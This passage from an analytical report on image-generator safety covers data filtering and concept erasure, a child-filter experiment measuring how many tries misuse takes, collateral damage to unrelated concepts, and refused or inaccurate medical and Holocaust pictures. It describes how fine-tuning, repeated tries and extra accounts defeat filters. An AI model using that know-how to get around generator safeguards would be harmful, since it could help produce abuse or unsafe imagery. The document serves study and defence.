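Fine-tuning can bring back a concept that an edit has only hidden, as Suriyakumar and colleagues found with celebrities. This doesn't explain the result here, because nobody had edited the filtered model and its filter had removed all the flagged pictures. Friedrich and colleagues think that fine-tuning made the models better at drawing realistic pictures in general, including unsafe ones. This general improvement may also contribute to a small rise after fine-tuning an edited model, but the rises that Suriyakumar and colleagues found after ESD are much too large to be explained this way.

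The fine-tuning was also unusually intensive. It ran for 20,000 steps with 256 pictures per step, so the models trained on each picture about 1,650 times. A shorter run might have had less effect.

Other changes after the main training can also raise the rate of unsafe pictures. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) studied models retrained to draw a picture in one to four steps instead of several dozen. These faster models were often more unsafe than the originals, and using fewer steps consistently raised the rate. Since the purpose of this retraining is speed, better picture quality may not be the only reason unsafe rates rise.

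### Seventeen released models

Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 released models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022 to models from 2026. Newer models tended to produce more unsafe pictures, but the rate for nudity stayed fairly flat while the rate for self-harm rose. This may be because developers have been filtering out sexual pictures but paying less attention to other categories.

The trend does not show that training data have become less safe, because the models differ in many other ways. Friedrich and colleagues argue that newer models may have higher rates simply because they follow prompts better and draw more realistically. Friedrich, the first author, works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux models and provided some of the study's computing power. The study tested several Flux models, so the company has an interest in an explanation that doesn't blame weaker safeguards.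 The team has released the trained models and the generated pictures to other researchers, who can use them to check the main experiment.

One of the team's own results is slight evidence against this explanation. Tripling the size of the experimental model, which might be expected to make it more capable, barely changed the filtered model's unsafe rate, from 16.6% to 16.3%.

But there is independent evidence that a model's understanding of prompts matters. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal language models, which process text and generate pictures. On a set of long, descriptive prompts, the Stable Diffusion models had average unsafe rates of 20% and 28%, while the multimodal models' averages ranged from 30% to 61%.

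Leng and colleagues then examined 50 prompts with complicated wording from the forum 4chan. The two Stable Diffusion models produced garbled pictures 80% and 66% of the time, and about as often when the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones. The safety classifier rated 99.4% of the garbled pictures from unsafe prompts as safe. When the researchers translated the long prompts into Chinese, both Stable Diffusion models had an unsafe rate of zero because they didn't understand it.

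## Can a harmful combination be prevented by filtering out one of its parts?

Removing known abuse images from the training data may not be enough, because a model can sometimes combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual pictures. In an October 2025 review of its work with AI companies, Thorn called such combinations a continuing risk and wrote that more companies needed a strategy for them.

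Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this problem concept fusion and demonstrate it with harmless attributes. They trained diffusion models on pictures of people with blonde hair and, separately, people in eyeglasses. The models could draw people with both, although no training picture showed the two together. They could do this only when there were enough training pictures.

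Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) asks developers of openly released models to make their best efforts to keep pictures of children and adult sexual content out of the same training set. Developers can do this by removing either one, so they don't have to remove every picture of children. The document rates the expected impact as "significant", the higher of its two grades, though it claims only that the separation makes misuse more difficult and makes the model less likely to combine the two by accident. It also acknowledges that heavy filtering could weaken a model in other ways.

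The shape experiments by Sethi and colleagues help explain why filtering out one part might work. In their tests of unseen combinations, each shape, colour or other value had appeared somewhere in training, so only the pairing was new. Models can often produce such combinations well, and a model trained on data with only the abuse images removed is in the same position. If a filter also removed every image of a child, the model would lack one part altogether, which is much harder to make up for. This argument depends on the filter finding nearly every image of a child.

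### How many children a filter misses

Creţu and colleagues tested how well filters can detect children in pictures. They compared more than 20 automatic methods on 10,000 captioned web pictures of people that annotators had labelled by hand. The best method that used only captions found 58.8% of the pictures with children, and the best that used only the images found 87.9%. The most sensitive method combined an image model with a list of 556 words for children. It found 93.9%, but it also flagged 35.0% of the pictures without a child. Some of these false alarms occurred because the method matched listed words inside longer ones, such as "brat" in "celebration".

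Stable Diffusion's first training set had 2.32 billion pictures. If 7% of them showed a child, as in one of the datasets that Creţu and colleagues used, the filter's 6.1% miss rate would leave nearly 10 million pictures of children in the set.

The filter also removed 27.2% of CC3M, a set of 2.3 million captioned web pictures, although only about 7% of the pictures in the set show children. Roughly three out of four removed pictures therefore had no child in them.

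The team also filtered LAION-Face, a set of 34.3 million pictures with human faces. The most sensitive method relied on commercial services and would have taken an estimated 11,920 days for this set, so the researchers reused their CC3M filter, which had found only 87.3% of the children in CC3M. Filtering LAION-Face took nine days on eight processors. At that speed, 100 processors could check 2.32 billion pictures in about seven weeks, which a large company could afford, so speed is less of a problem than accuracy.

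The researchers estimated that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face, or about 0.6% and 2.1% of the filtered datasets. The models trained on these datasets therefore still learned from pictures of children, so the experiment tests a realistic but imperfect filter.

### Measuring difficulty in tries

Creţu and colleagues could not test sexual images of children for legal and ethical reasons, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, with the glasses representing sexual content. They chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether that person looks like a child. The filter removed children but not glasses, just as a developer might filter out children but leave adult sexual content in the data.

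To define difficulty, they borrowed an idea from cryptography and treated misuse as a game between a user and the developer. The user wins if the model produces the wanted picture. If each try succeeds with probability r, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The difficulty is the smallest n for which this reaches 95%. A difficulty of 12, for example, means that 12 failures in a row have a probability of about 5%:

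(1 − r)¹² = 0.05, so 1 − r ≈ 0.78 and r ≈ 22%

At that rate, a user would need between four and five tries on average.

A developer could call a model secure against a given kind of misuse if a user would need longer than some limit to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example. If making and checking a picture took five seconds, a user could try about 126 million times in 20 years, so the success rate per try would have to be below about one in 42 million.

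The team trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets, keeping everything else the same. More than 1,100 people recruited online then rated the models' pictures, giving about five ratings for each. They rated their confidence that a picture showed a child wearing glasses from −3 to 3, and the team counted any rating above zero as a success.

### A few more tries and older faces

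The filtered models needed 7 to 12 tries, depending on the dataset and the type of prompt. In *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Koltermann (2026) says filtering added up to about 10 prompts, which suggests that an unfiltered model needed only two or three. Creţu told Koltermann that filtering makes such pictures harder to generate, but "not hard enough to stop a determined user".

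Filtering had a clearer effect on age. Raters judged the children drawn by the filtered models to be 6.5 to 7.9 years older than those from the unfiltered models. The average apparent age rose from between 7 and 8 to about 15. One likely reason is that teenagers are harder to tell from adults, so the filter may have missed more of them than of younger children.

This change also means that the filter did somewhat more than the figure of 12 tries suggests. A picture of someone who looked 16 still counted as a success, and the filtered models would have needed more tries if the researchers had counted only younger children. But US law defines this material as showing anyone under 18, so looking 16 rather than younger doesn't make a picture lawful.

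Fine-tuning on pictures of children removed most of the filter's effect. The model trained on CC3M then needed one more try than its unfiltered counterpart, and the one trained on LAION-Face needed no extra tries. The age gap shrank to 2.6 and 3.3 years. A more accurate filter would not prevent this, because the team's experiment with a cartoon character showed that fine-tuning can teach a model a concept absent from its original training data.

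The filter also made no significant difference when the researchers adapted models to depict a particular child. This result comes from a small sample and only five raters, all on the research team, but it suggests that filtering wouldn't protect a child whose photographs an offender already has.

### Playgrounds and mothers

Filtering out pictures of children also reduces what a model can learn about the other things in those pictures. Creţu and colleagues first looked for damage with CMMD, a newer measure that, like FID, compares generated pictures with real ones. Six of their eight comparisons showed no significant change. In the other two, the score got slightly worse, but they couldn't tell from it which pictures were responsible.

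They then looked at "playground", "woman" and "mother", three concepts that often appear with children. Each model generated 50 pictures for each word, and people rated the results.

| Concept | Filtered CC3M | Filtered LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | No significant change | Raters' confidence that the picture showed a playground fell by 2.3 points on the seven-point scale |
| Woman | No significant change | More paintings and other stylised pictures |
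| Mother | 12.5 years older; easier to recognise as an adult woman | 8.8 years older; more stylised pictures |

The difference for playgrounds probably comes from the datasets. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and most people in playgrounds are children, so the filter may have removed nearly all the pictures of playgrounds. In CC3M, more than half of the pictures show no people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds probably remained.

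Koltermann reports that the unfiltered models often drew mothers with babies. After filtering, the babies disappeared, as intended, but the women in the images were also older. We would expect this if the filter removed mostly younger mothers, who are more likely to be pictured with a small child. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings, though they didn't measure this.

A filter with fewer false alarms solved some of these problems and caused others. On LAION-Face, mothers were no longer significantly older and women were no longer more stylised. But on CC3M, the model produced fewer recognisable playgrounds than the unfiltered one, and its mothers were more stylised. The team trained only one model with each filter on each dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

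With a larger dataset, a model would probably still learn to draw playgrounds, because more pictures of them would remain after filtering. But the effect on mothers could persist, because if the filter removes a larger share of the pictures of young mothers than of older ones, young mothers will be underrepresented however large the dataset is.

### How much the stand-in can show

The models in this experiment were small by commercial standards, and Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective for larger ones. They attribute the filtered LAION-Face model needing fewer tries than the filtered CC3M model to its larger training set. But the share of child pictures left in that set was also more than three times as high. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number, at least for a fixed amount of training. The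 comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to the size of the training set.

It is also unclear how much of the result is due to composition. The filter targeted all pictures of children, so some of the thousands it missed may have shown children wearing glasses. The experiment by Kale and colleagues is better evidence of composition because its training data contained no examples of the combination. But it didn't remove most examples of one part, as a child filter does.

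Glasses may also be easier to combine with a child than sexual content would be. People of many ages wear glasses, so a model can learn how glasses look apart from the wearer, whereas adult sexual content shows only adults. In the shape experiments by Sethi and colleagues, models combined attributes much more reliably when they had seen each one in several combinations. This suggests that a model could need more attempts to produce abuse material than to produce a child wearing glasses. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that abuse material is more complex, and that their pictures mostly show faces and clothed people.

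More capable models could reduce that difference, so the real case could take more or fewer than 12 tries. The result does show that a filter that removes about 94% of child pictures doesn't stop a model from drawing children. This weakens the case for relying on such a filter, whatever the second part of the combination is.

Researchers can't easily resolve the uncertainty by testing whether a generator can produce child sexual abuse material. According to Kale and colleagues, law enforcement is the only group in the United States that is allowed to generate this material for an assessment, and it may lack the money or expertise. Hotlines such as NCMEC can hold abuse images but can't test what a generator produces. Gaussian probing, the audit by Suriyakumar and colleagues, doesn't test whether a base model can produce this material either.

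Thorn suggests testing separately, within the limits of the law, whether a model can draw adult sexual content and whether it can draw realistic children. A model that does both well, and is good at combining concepts in general, may be able to produce abuse material. This test is indirect, but it would reveal a child filter that had failed. Kale and colleagues also want legal ways for approved institutions to test directly, under secure conditions, whether a model can produce such material.

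### What a delay is worth

Thorn claimed only that separating the two parts would make misuse harder, and the experiment supports that. A filter may also help users who aren't trying to get around it, because a model that tends to draw older people is less likely to produce a sexualised picture of a young child by accident. Creţu and colleagues tested people who were trying to obtain a particular picture, so their figures don't measure this benefit.

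Extra tries matter more in a closed service, where each one gives the company another chance to notice. Suppose a filter lowers the success rate from 78%, which corresponds to a difficulty of two tries, to 22%. Suppose also that the service blocks 90% of the requests and closes the account at the first block. The chance that the user obtains a picture before losing the account is then

without the filter: (0.1 × 0.78) / (0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9) ≈ 8.0%

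with the filter: (0.1 × 0.22) / (0.1 × 0.22 + 0.9) ≈ 2.4%

In this example, a filter that is easy to overcome on its own reduces the risk by about two thirds. The calculation assumes the service is equally likely to block every request and the user can't open another account. Creţu and colleagues warn that offenders are highly motivated and may use several accounts. They tested the filter alone and call for research on how it works with other safeguards.

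The children's older appearance may also make a model less useful to offenders. Creţu and colleagues argue that preventing every picture that someone might classify as abuse is probably impossible, partly because people disagree about whether a picture shows a child at all. They suggest aiming for models that offenders no longer find useful. By that standard, an age shift of several years is a benefit, though nobody has measured how much it would discourage offenders.

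Neither benefit lasts long in an open-weight model. Users can try as often as they like without anyone noticing, and fine-tuning removes most of the age difference. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from openly released models, and Thorn addressed its recommendation to the developers of such models. This filter would be least useful to those developers, who most need protection within the model.

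Developers could instead remove adult sexual content, which Thorn's recommendation also allows. Creţu and colleagues didn't test this option, and the filter in Stable Diffusion 2 was far from complete. It may still be the better choice for a general-purpose model, because ordinary users are more likely to need pictures of families, schools and playgrounds than pornography. An offender could also restore the missing content by fine-tuning.

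Kale and colleagues therefore propose research on models that resist being trained on both parts together but still allow harmless fine-tuning. Earlier work has produced models that lose their abilities when fine-tuned for a particular forbidden task, but blocking two subjects only in combination is largely unexplored. Many methods for making a model resistant also need examples of the forbidden material, which most researchers can't legally use.

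## What do filtering and erasure do to pictures nobody meant to change?

Filtering out children made the mothers in a model's pictures look older. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the edits that made erased concepts hardest to recover also did the most harm to unrelated concepts. These side effects, often called collateral damage, are hard to avoid because concepts share parameters. A model uses many of the same parameters to draw cats and lynxes, since both have fur, whiskers and pointed ears, so an edit aimed at cats also affects lynxes.

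A single matrix of the kind that UCE edits shows the effect. Suppose an edit makes the word "cat" produce the output of some replacement, and makes the smallest change to the matrix that achieves this. The output for any other word then changes by

overlap × (output for the replacement − old output for "cat")

The overlap is (c_cat · c_other) / (c_cat · c_cat), where c is a word's encoding. If the overlap is 0.8 for "lynx" and 0.1 for "house", the output for "lynx" moves 80% as far as the output for "cat", and the output for "house" moves 10% as far. Real networks have many layers and don't behave this neatly, but the formula suggests that the damage should be greatest for concepts closely related to "cat", and that it should depend on what replaces "cat".

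### Cats, lynxes and houses

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts. For each concept to erase, it lists paraphrases that should disappear too, such as "kitten" for "cat", and similar concepts that should survive, such as lynxes and tigers. The object tests also include unrelated things, such as houses. A language model suggested related concepts, and people removed any that existing generators drew poorly.

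The team applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each concept, they used more than ten prompts, generated ten pictures per prompt, and classified the pictures with CLIP. The table shows how often CLIP recognised each animal or object after the team erased "cat".

| Method | Cat | Kitten | Lynx | Tiger | Panther | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
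| ESD | 14% | 29% | 75% | 94% | 42% | 100% |
| UCE | 47% | 73% | 69% | 90% | 68% | 100% |
| Receler | 5% | 2% | 12% | 27% | 15% | 100% |
| MACE | 7% | 31% | 69% | 86% | 45% | 100% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19% | 87% | 74% | 99% | 77% | 100% |

The methods did not harm pictures of houses, but they all made lynxes less recognisable. Receler removed cats and kittens most thoroughly, but it also removed most of the other felines. AdvUnlearn damaged lynxes even though it failed to remove most kittens.

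CLIP is less reliable for some other animals. It recognised a seal in only 53% of the unedited model's seal pictures, and three of the edits meant to erase seals raised that figure to between 67% and 74%. Averages over ten erased objects are therefore more reliable. Four of the methods lowered accuracy on similar concepts from 85.0% to about 65%. UCE lowered it only to 82.7%, but left the erased object recognisable in 41.8% of pictures.

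Erasure damaged artists' styles more. Accuracy on similar artists fell from 69.0% to 27.4% with AdvUnlearn and to 22.8% with Receler. Erasure also affected concepts that look nothing like the erased one. After the team erased "lock", accuracy on keys, which people often mention and photograph with locks, dropped from 98% to between 30% and 83%, depending on the method.

A classifier can recognise a tiger even when its legs are in the wrong place, so Amara and colleagues used a second model, trained on human feedback, to score pictures for visible distortions. Higher scores mean fewer distortions. When they erased "cat", the score fell from 87.7 to 74.6 for AdvUnlearn, 73.5 for MACE and 72.4 for UCE. UCE kept similar concepts recognisable more often than the other methods did, but its pictures were no less distorted. Eleven people who compared pairs of pictures also preferred the unedited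 model's pictures to UCE's.

### Red cars and wooden birds

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark, which arranges 79 everyday objects in a hierarchy. For example, "vehicle" is above "car", which is above "red car" and "small red metallic car". A prompt can give an object one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. Any of these can also be left out, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. The team tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with four pictures per prompt. It then repeated tests of four of them on versions 1.5 and 2.1 and found similar side effects.

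After the edits, CLIP still detected the erased object in 23% to 34% of pictures whose prompts named it or one of its variants. Accuracy on the concepts meant to be kept fell from 92.2% to between 53.3% and 66.9%, with the largest drops for those closest to the erased object. For example, erasing "cup" cut accuracy on wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47% across the four methods in that comparison.

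These losses are much larger than those in EraseBench, where the houses survived every edit. This may be because the concepts to be preserved include odd combinations, such as a small green rubber elephant, which an edit may disrupt more easily than a plain house.

Saha and colleagues also tested whether erasing a broad category removes its members. After they erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced pictures that CLIP classed as vehicles 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 96% before the edit. Results for animals and food were nearly as bad, while the rate for kitchen items fell from 95% to between 59% and 66%. Some of the categories are artificial, such as "outdoor", which includes benches and parking meters that nobody would expect erasing the word to remove. But the results for vehicles and animals suggest that a developer who erases "weapon" should not assume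 that guns and knives will disappear too.

Models edited to erase all 63 variants of "couch" at once still drew couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked better.

Another side effect appears when a prompt includes the erased object and a second object. With benches erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. The unedited model gave the first object's attribute to the second in 35% of pictures, and the edited models did so in 52% to 61%. The edit had suppressed the bench but not the adjective, and maps of the network's attention show the influence of "wooden" moving from the bench to the bird.

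Sizes leaked to other objects more than colours or materials did, but this may be partly because of how size was measured. If a large couch disappears from a picture, a donut that was next to it may take up more of the frame and so count as large.

### What takes the erased concept's place

Many erasure methods train the model to respond to the erased name as it would to a replacement, often an empty prompt. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of replacement matters. They used 25 objects in five groups, such as dog breeds and musical instruments, and generated 500 pictures of each object after every edit.

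When the replacement was an empty prompt, the damage stayed mostly within the erased object's own group, as the overlap formula predicts. But erasing one object could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Two objects, the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), also got worse whatever the team erased, even Taylor Swift or nudity. The unedited model had drawn them recognisably only about 60% to 80% of the time. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two fragile objects were the bell cote and the projector. Concepts that a model has barely learned therefore seem at risk from any edit. EraseBench probably misses much of this damage, because its makers removed the concepts that generators struggled with.

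Bui and colleagues then chose one object from each group and tried seven replacements for it. The results for the English springer, a breed of spaniel, were roughly as follows.

| Replacement | Erasure | Damage to other dogs |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym | Weakest | Least |
| A close relative, such as the Clumber spaniel | Effective | Small |
| The general category, "dog" | Slightly weaker | Noticeable |
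| Something unrelated, or an empty prompt | Effective | Large |

A closely related concept works well as a replacement because its output already resembles that of the erased concept, so the edit has less to change. Amara and colleagues used an empty prompt for every method that needed a replacement, so a better choice might have prevented some of the damage they found. They also tried replacing Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism", but this didn't help consistently, which agrees with the poor results for general categories.

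Developers can also list concepts that an edit must preserve. When cats were erased in EraseBench, adding similar animals to that list improved pictures of those animals, though not to their original quality. Adding houses and boats didn't help. But adding more of the similar animals also made cats reappear more often.

Bui and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), chooses the replacement automatically. If c_e is the erased concept and c_t the replacement, its objective is

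‖ε_θ(c_e) − ε_θ*(c_t)‖² + λ ‖ε_θ(c_t) − ε_θ*(c_t)‖²

θ* is the original parameters, θ is the edited ones, and λ weights the second term. Training adjusts θ to minimise the sum, while a search looks for the c_t that maximises it. The first term keeps the search away from synonyms, whose output is too close to that of the erased concept. The second term is largest for whatever the edit disturbs most, usually a close neighbour.

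A close neighbour of a harmful concept may itself be borderline. After the team erased nudity with AGE, a detector still found exposed body parts in 5.1% of pictures, compared with 3.6% for AP, an earlier method from some of the same researchers. Those figures include uncertain detections. Part of the difference may be harmless, because the detector also counts feet, which AGE tends to preserve. When the team counted only more confident detections, AGE did slightly better than AP, with 1.5% against 1.7%.

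### The mangled bodies of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

Filtering's effect on other pictures is harder to measure, because researchers rarely have an unfiltered copy of the same model for comparison. The best-known dispute concerns Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an open-weight model that Stability AI released in June 2024. Stability AI promised realistic hands and faces in *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*. According to Techzine's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a step back for AI images of humans*, users soon shared pictures of people with three legs, or with arms that merged into their legs. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* reports that even a simple request for a person napping in a living room produced a monstrous figure.

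Many users blamed the errors on the company's removal of nudity from the training data. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* treats this as an understandable assumption and cites a section on "Pre-Training Mitigation" in the company's research paper. That heading makes some filtering likely, but it doesn't show that filtering caused the errors.

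Stability AI's *License Update* gives a different account, attributing the problems mainly to "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". It doesn't mention a nudity filter or explain why those poses were rare. The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3* mentions particular trouble generating people lying on grass.

The two explanations are compatible. A filter that flags bare skin could remove many pictures of people lying on beaches or beds, making that pose rare in the training data. The filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 had already removed many harmless pictures of people. But the model also drew mangled fingers, and a nudity filter should leave plenty of pictures of hands. The model's new architecture or its training may have contributed too. The users' explanation remains a conjecture until someone tests it by training the same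 model without the filter.

The company's own tests evidently missed the problem. In those tests, the new model appeared to be better than its predecessor, SDXL, in most cases, which can be true even if it often fails to draw a person lying down.

### How an average hides a loss

Friedrich and colleagues trained the same model with and without a filter and found no measurable loss in quality. This is good evidence that a light filter does little harm to ordinary pictures. But their filter removed only 1.2% of the training pictures, and their main quality scores came from 30,000 captions in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Pictures of a subject that rarely appears in those captions can get much worse without noticeably changing the scores.

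Suppose 30 of the 30,000 captions describe people lying down, and filtering lowers the CLIP score for each of those pictures from 30 to 20, a very large drop. The average score falls by only 30 × 10 / 30,000, or 0.01. FID is no more sensitive. If one picture in a thousand changes, the batch's average features move by only a thousandth of that change, and FID squares this shift, so the shift counts for even less.

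A model can have a better FID even when its output is less varied. The model that Friedrich and colleagues trained on only 100,000 pictures had less varied output on their safety prompts, but its FID on the COCO captions was slightly better than the FID of the model trained on nearly 8 million (26.5 against 27.9).

The erasure tests by Bui and colleagues contain a clear example of a hidden loss. The researchers erased five of ten object classes at once, then checked whether a classifier's top five guesses for pictures of the other five classes still included the right label. They also calculated FID and CLIP scores on COCO captions.

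| Method | Kept classes recognised | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 97.6% | 16.1 | 26.4 |
| AGE | 95.6% | 16.1 | 26.0 |
| AP | 79.9% | 16.3 | 26.1 |
| MACE | 72.8% | 16.9 | 24.9 |
| Concept Ablation | 66.5% | 16.6 | 25.8 |
| ESD | 56.1% | 17.9 | 24.5 |
| UCE | 49.5% | 19.1 | 21.4 |

After Concept Ablation, the classifier failed to recognise about a third of the pictures of objects that were not meant to be erased, yet FID rose by only half a point. AP's CLIP score was slightly higher than AGE's, although AP did far more damage to the kept classes. UCE preserved similar concepts best in EraseBench but did worst here, perhaps because this edit removed five classes at once.

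### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would compare two models that differ only in the edit or the filter, and report results for each subject separately. It should include subjects closely related to the target, things that often appear with it, and things the original model already draws poorly. Houses and hot-air balloons are useful controls, but are among the least likely to show any damage. The test should also use prompts that combine several objects, to check whether one object's attributes appear on another.

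Testers also need about 200 pictures of each subject from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. People should examine some of these pictures, because a classifier may count a picture of a person as correct even if the person has three legs.

Tests of filtering should also compare the filtered model with one trained after removing the same number of pictures at random. Otherwise, testers can't tell whether generated pictures of a subject got worse because the filter removed particular pictures or because the training set shrank. They should also train each version several times, since results can differ by chance between training runs.

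Testers should report how much an erasure method damages other pictures together with how well it erases its target, because a method that changes almost nothing will do very little harm. This may partly explain UCE's good record in EraseBench, since nearly half of its pictures for "cat" still showed a cat after the erasure.

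## What is lost in medicine, history and news?

A picture of a naked body can come from a pornographic site, an anatomy course or the liberation of a concentration camp. A swastika can appear in propaganda or in a museum's archive. The difference is often who made the picture and why, which a filter can't detect from the picture alone.

Automatic judges can make this mistake even with art. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), a paper on removing nudity and other concepts, prints a sample verdict from one. The judge correctly describes a white statue of a naked woman, then marks it as a violation. By that measure, an edit that stopped a model from drawing classical sculpture would count as a success. Filters on training data have the same problem. The filter OpenAI used for the small public version of GLIDE removed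 pictures with swastikas, and so presumably many photographs of Nazi Germany.

Safety measures aren't always to blame when a generator fails to produce a useful medical or historical picture. The web may have too few good pictures of the subject for the model to learn it. When a safety measure is to blame, it may be a filter that removed the subject from the training data, an edit that damaged the model, or a safeguard outside the model that refused a request the model could have met. Refusals are usually easy to recognise because the user gets a message instead of a picture. Bad pictures are much harder to explain without an unfiltered or unedited copy of the same model for comparison.

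### Medicine: blocked words and invented hearts

In 2023, a journalist asked Midjourney and DALL·E 2 for a picture of abortion pills in the style of Matisse, and both blocked the request. According to The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion*, Midjourney also blocked "placenta", "cervix" and "fallopian tubes" but allowed "liver" and "kidney". It generated images of a stethoscope but not a speculum, a basic tool for gynaecological examinations. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said he was testing a system that wouldn't rely on banned words, so these examples don't show what the service blocks today.

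The blocks were safeguards outside the model, and the model itself also had problems. When a different spelling of one medical term got past the list, Midjourney produced pictures of naked and injured women. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, suspected that the training data contained a lot of pornography and few ordinary pictures of abortion care. If he was right, removing the block would not have given a doctor a usable illustration.

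Generators also make serious mistakes on medical subjects that nobody blocks. In a review of the field, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*, list 15 studies that directly evaluated generated medical images. In one of them, by Temsah and colleagues, 33 health professionals rated 110 pictures by DALL·E 3 of normal hearts and hearts with birth defects. They judged 80.8% anatomically wrong or fabricated and 78.1% unusable for teaching. (These are probably shares of the 3,630 ratings, since neither matches a whole number of pictures.)

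These errors may not come from safety measures. Few developers would try to stop a model from drawing hearts, and a nudity or violence filter would be unlikely to cause the errors in the text inside the pictures, which was wrong 85.2% of the time. A simpler explanation is that a heart has many parts that must connect in exactly the right way, though a filter for gore might have removed some photographs of open-heart surgery. Other studies in the review found similar errors in pictures of small openings in the skull, blood vessels in the brain and the steps of eye operations. In one study of corneal transplants, illustrations made by people scored 97.1%, while those from DALL·E 3 and a specialised illustration system scored 29.2% and 37.5%.

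Results were slightly better for skin conditions. For *Image Generation of Common Dermatological Diagnoses by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kooper-Johnson, Lim and colleagues had DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 each draw ten common conditions, such as acne and psoriasis. They mixed these pictures with ten clinical photographs and asked six doctors to diagnose them. Their diagnoses were correct for 25% of the DALL·E 2 pictures, 57% of the DALL·E 3 pictures and 72% of the photographs. OpenAI relaxed its training filters between the two models, but that may not explain the improvement, because DALL·E 3 differed in many other ways and the study had only ten pictures from each model. Only two of the 20 generated pictures appeared to show darker skin, and none showed an older person. Kooper-Johnson and colleagues call for better and more inclusive training data.

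Refusals still affect some medical work. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared four generators on subjects including internal organs, dissected bodies and genital anatomy, and content restrictions interfered with some prompts. They also found that attractive pictures lacked important anatomical features. A teacher using these services could therefore have one request refused and then get an inaccurate picture for another, for unrelated reasons.

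### History: refused pictures and fabricated ones

The Landecker Digital Memory Lab at the University of Sussex, which studies how digital media affect Holocaust memory and education, reported in a policy briefing that commercial image generators refuse almost every request for a Holocaust picture. Computer Weekly's *Researchers say AI fails to describe complexities of Holocaust* includes the lab's example of DALL·E, which would offer only substitutes such as a wreath, elderly hands and a barbed wire fence, or something like a ghost in a library. The article doesn't give the number of requests the lab made, so "almost every" describes the lab's experience rather than a measured rate.

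In *AI, Holocaust Distortion and Education*, Richardson-Walden asks whether the Holocaust could fade from public consciousness if people come to rely on image generators for their picture of the past and the generators don't show it. If a model readily draws other historical events but returns a wreath for this one, users might get the impression that there is nothing to see. She also calls the restrictions a relief, because they stop people from simply inventing their own version of the Holocaust. She wants developers to find a middle ground with the help of historians.

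The restrictions don't stop people from inventing history. *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology* (Wise, 2025) describes a Facebook picture captioned as the liberation of Auschwitz in which the prisoners are well dressed and well fed. With free generators, Wise's fact-checking team took seconds to make a realistic picture of Hitler and Churchill embracing. Refusals can block a teacher without protecting the historical record, because people who want a fake can try another service or an open-weight model.

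Memorial institutions are more worried about the fakes. On January 13, 2026, the Digital History and Memory network's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* described invented scenes of crying children behind barbed wire and of prisoners reunited with their liberators. Some accounts post these to earn advertising money, and others to blur the distinction between victims and perpetrators. The signatories fear that users will start to doubt authentic documents too. They ask social media platforms to look for such pictures without waiting for complaints, let users report them as misinformation, cut off the accounts' income, label all AI-generated content and work with memorials to improve detection.

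Rinke and Mackenzie reported for Reuters that the signatories include memorials at Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald and Dachau, and that Germany's state minister for culture supported labelling the pictures and removing them where necessary. TikTok said it wanted to stop the accounts from earning money, but no American social media company had replied when CBS News published *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop" rewriting history*.

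The letter is compatible with Richardson-Walden's warning, because it is about what platforms spread and she was discussing what generators refuse. The letter even says that AI can be useful in historical education. The harder disagreement is over whether anyone should generate pictures of the Holocaust at all. In *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), the digital historian Jana Keck advises institutions not to use diffusion models for this purpose. Some institutions have already generated imagined pictures of survivors as children, often without clear labels. Keck objects that the models fill gaps in the record with whatever is common on the web, and repeatedly draw women as implausibly young, slim and conventionally attractive.

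That failure comes from what the model learned, so removing every safeguard wouldn't correct it. If Keck is right, a refusal does very little harm to historical education, provided that the service tells the user where to find real photographs. A picture of a wreath with no explanation is worse than a plain refusal with a link to an archive. In her chapter in the same collection, Richardson-Walden puts less weight on generated pictures than she did in her earlier warning. She suggests that AI would be most useful for sorting and analysing large collections, and that teachers should help students understand how these systems work.

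### News: a war without the wounded

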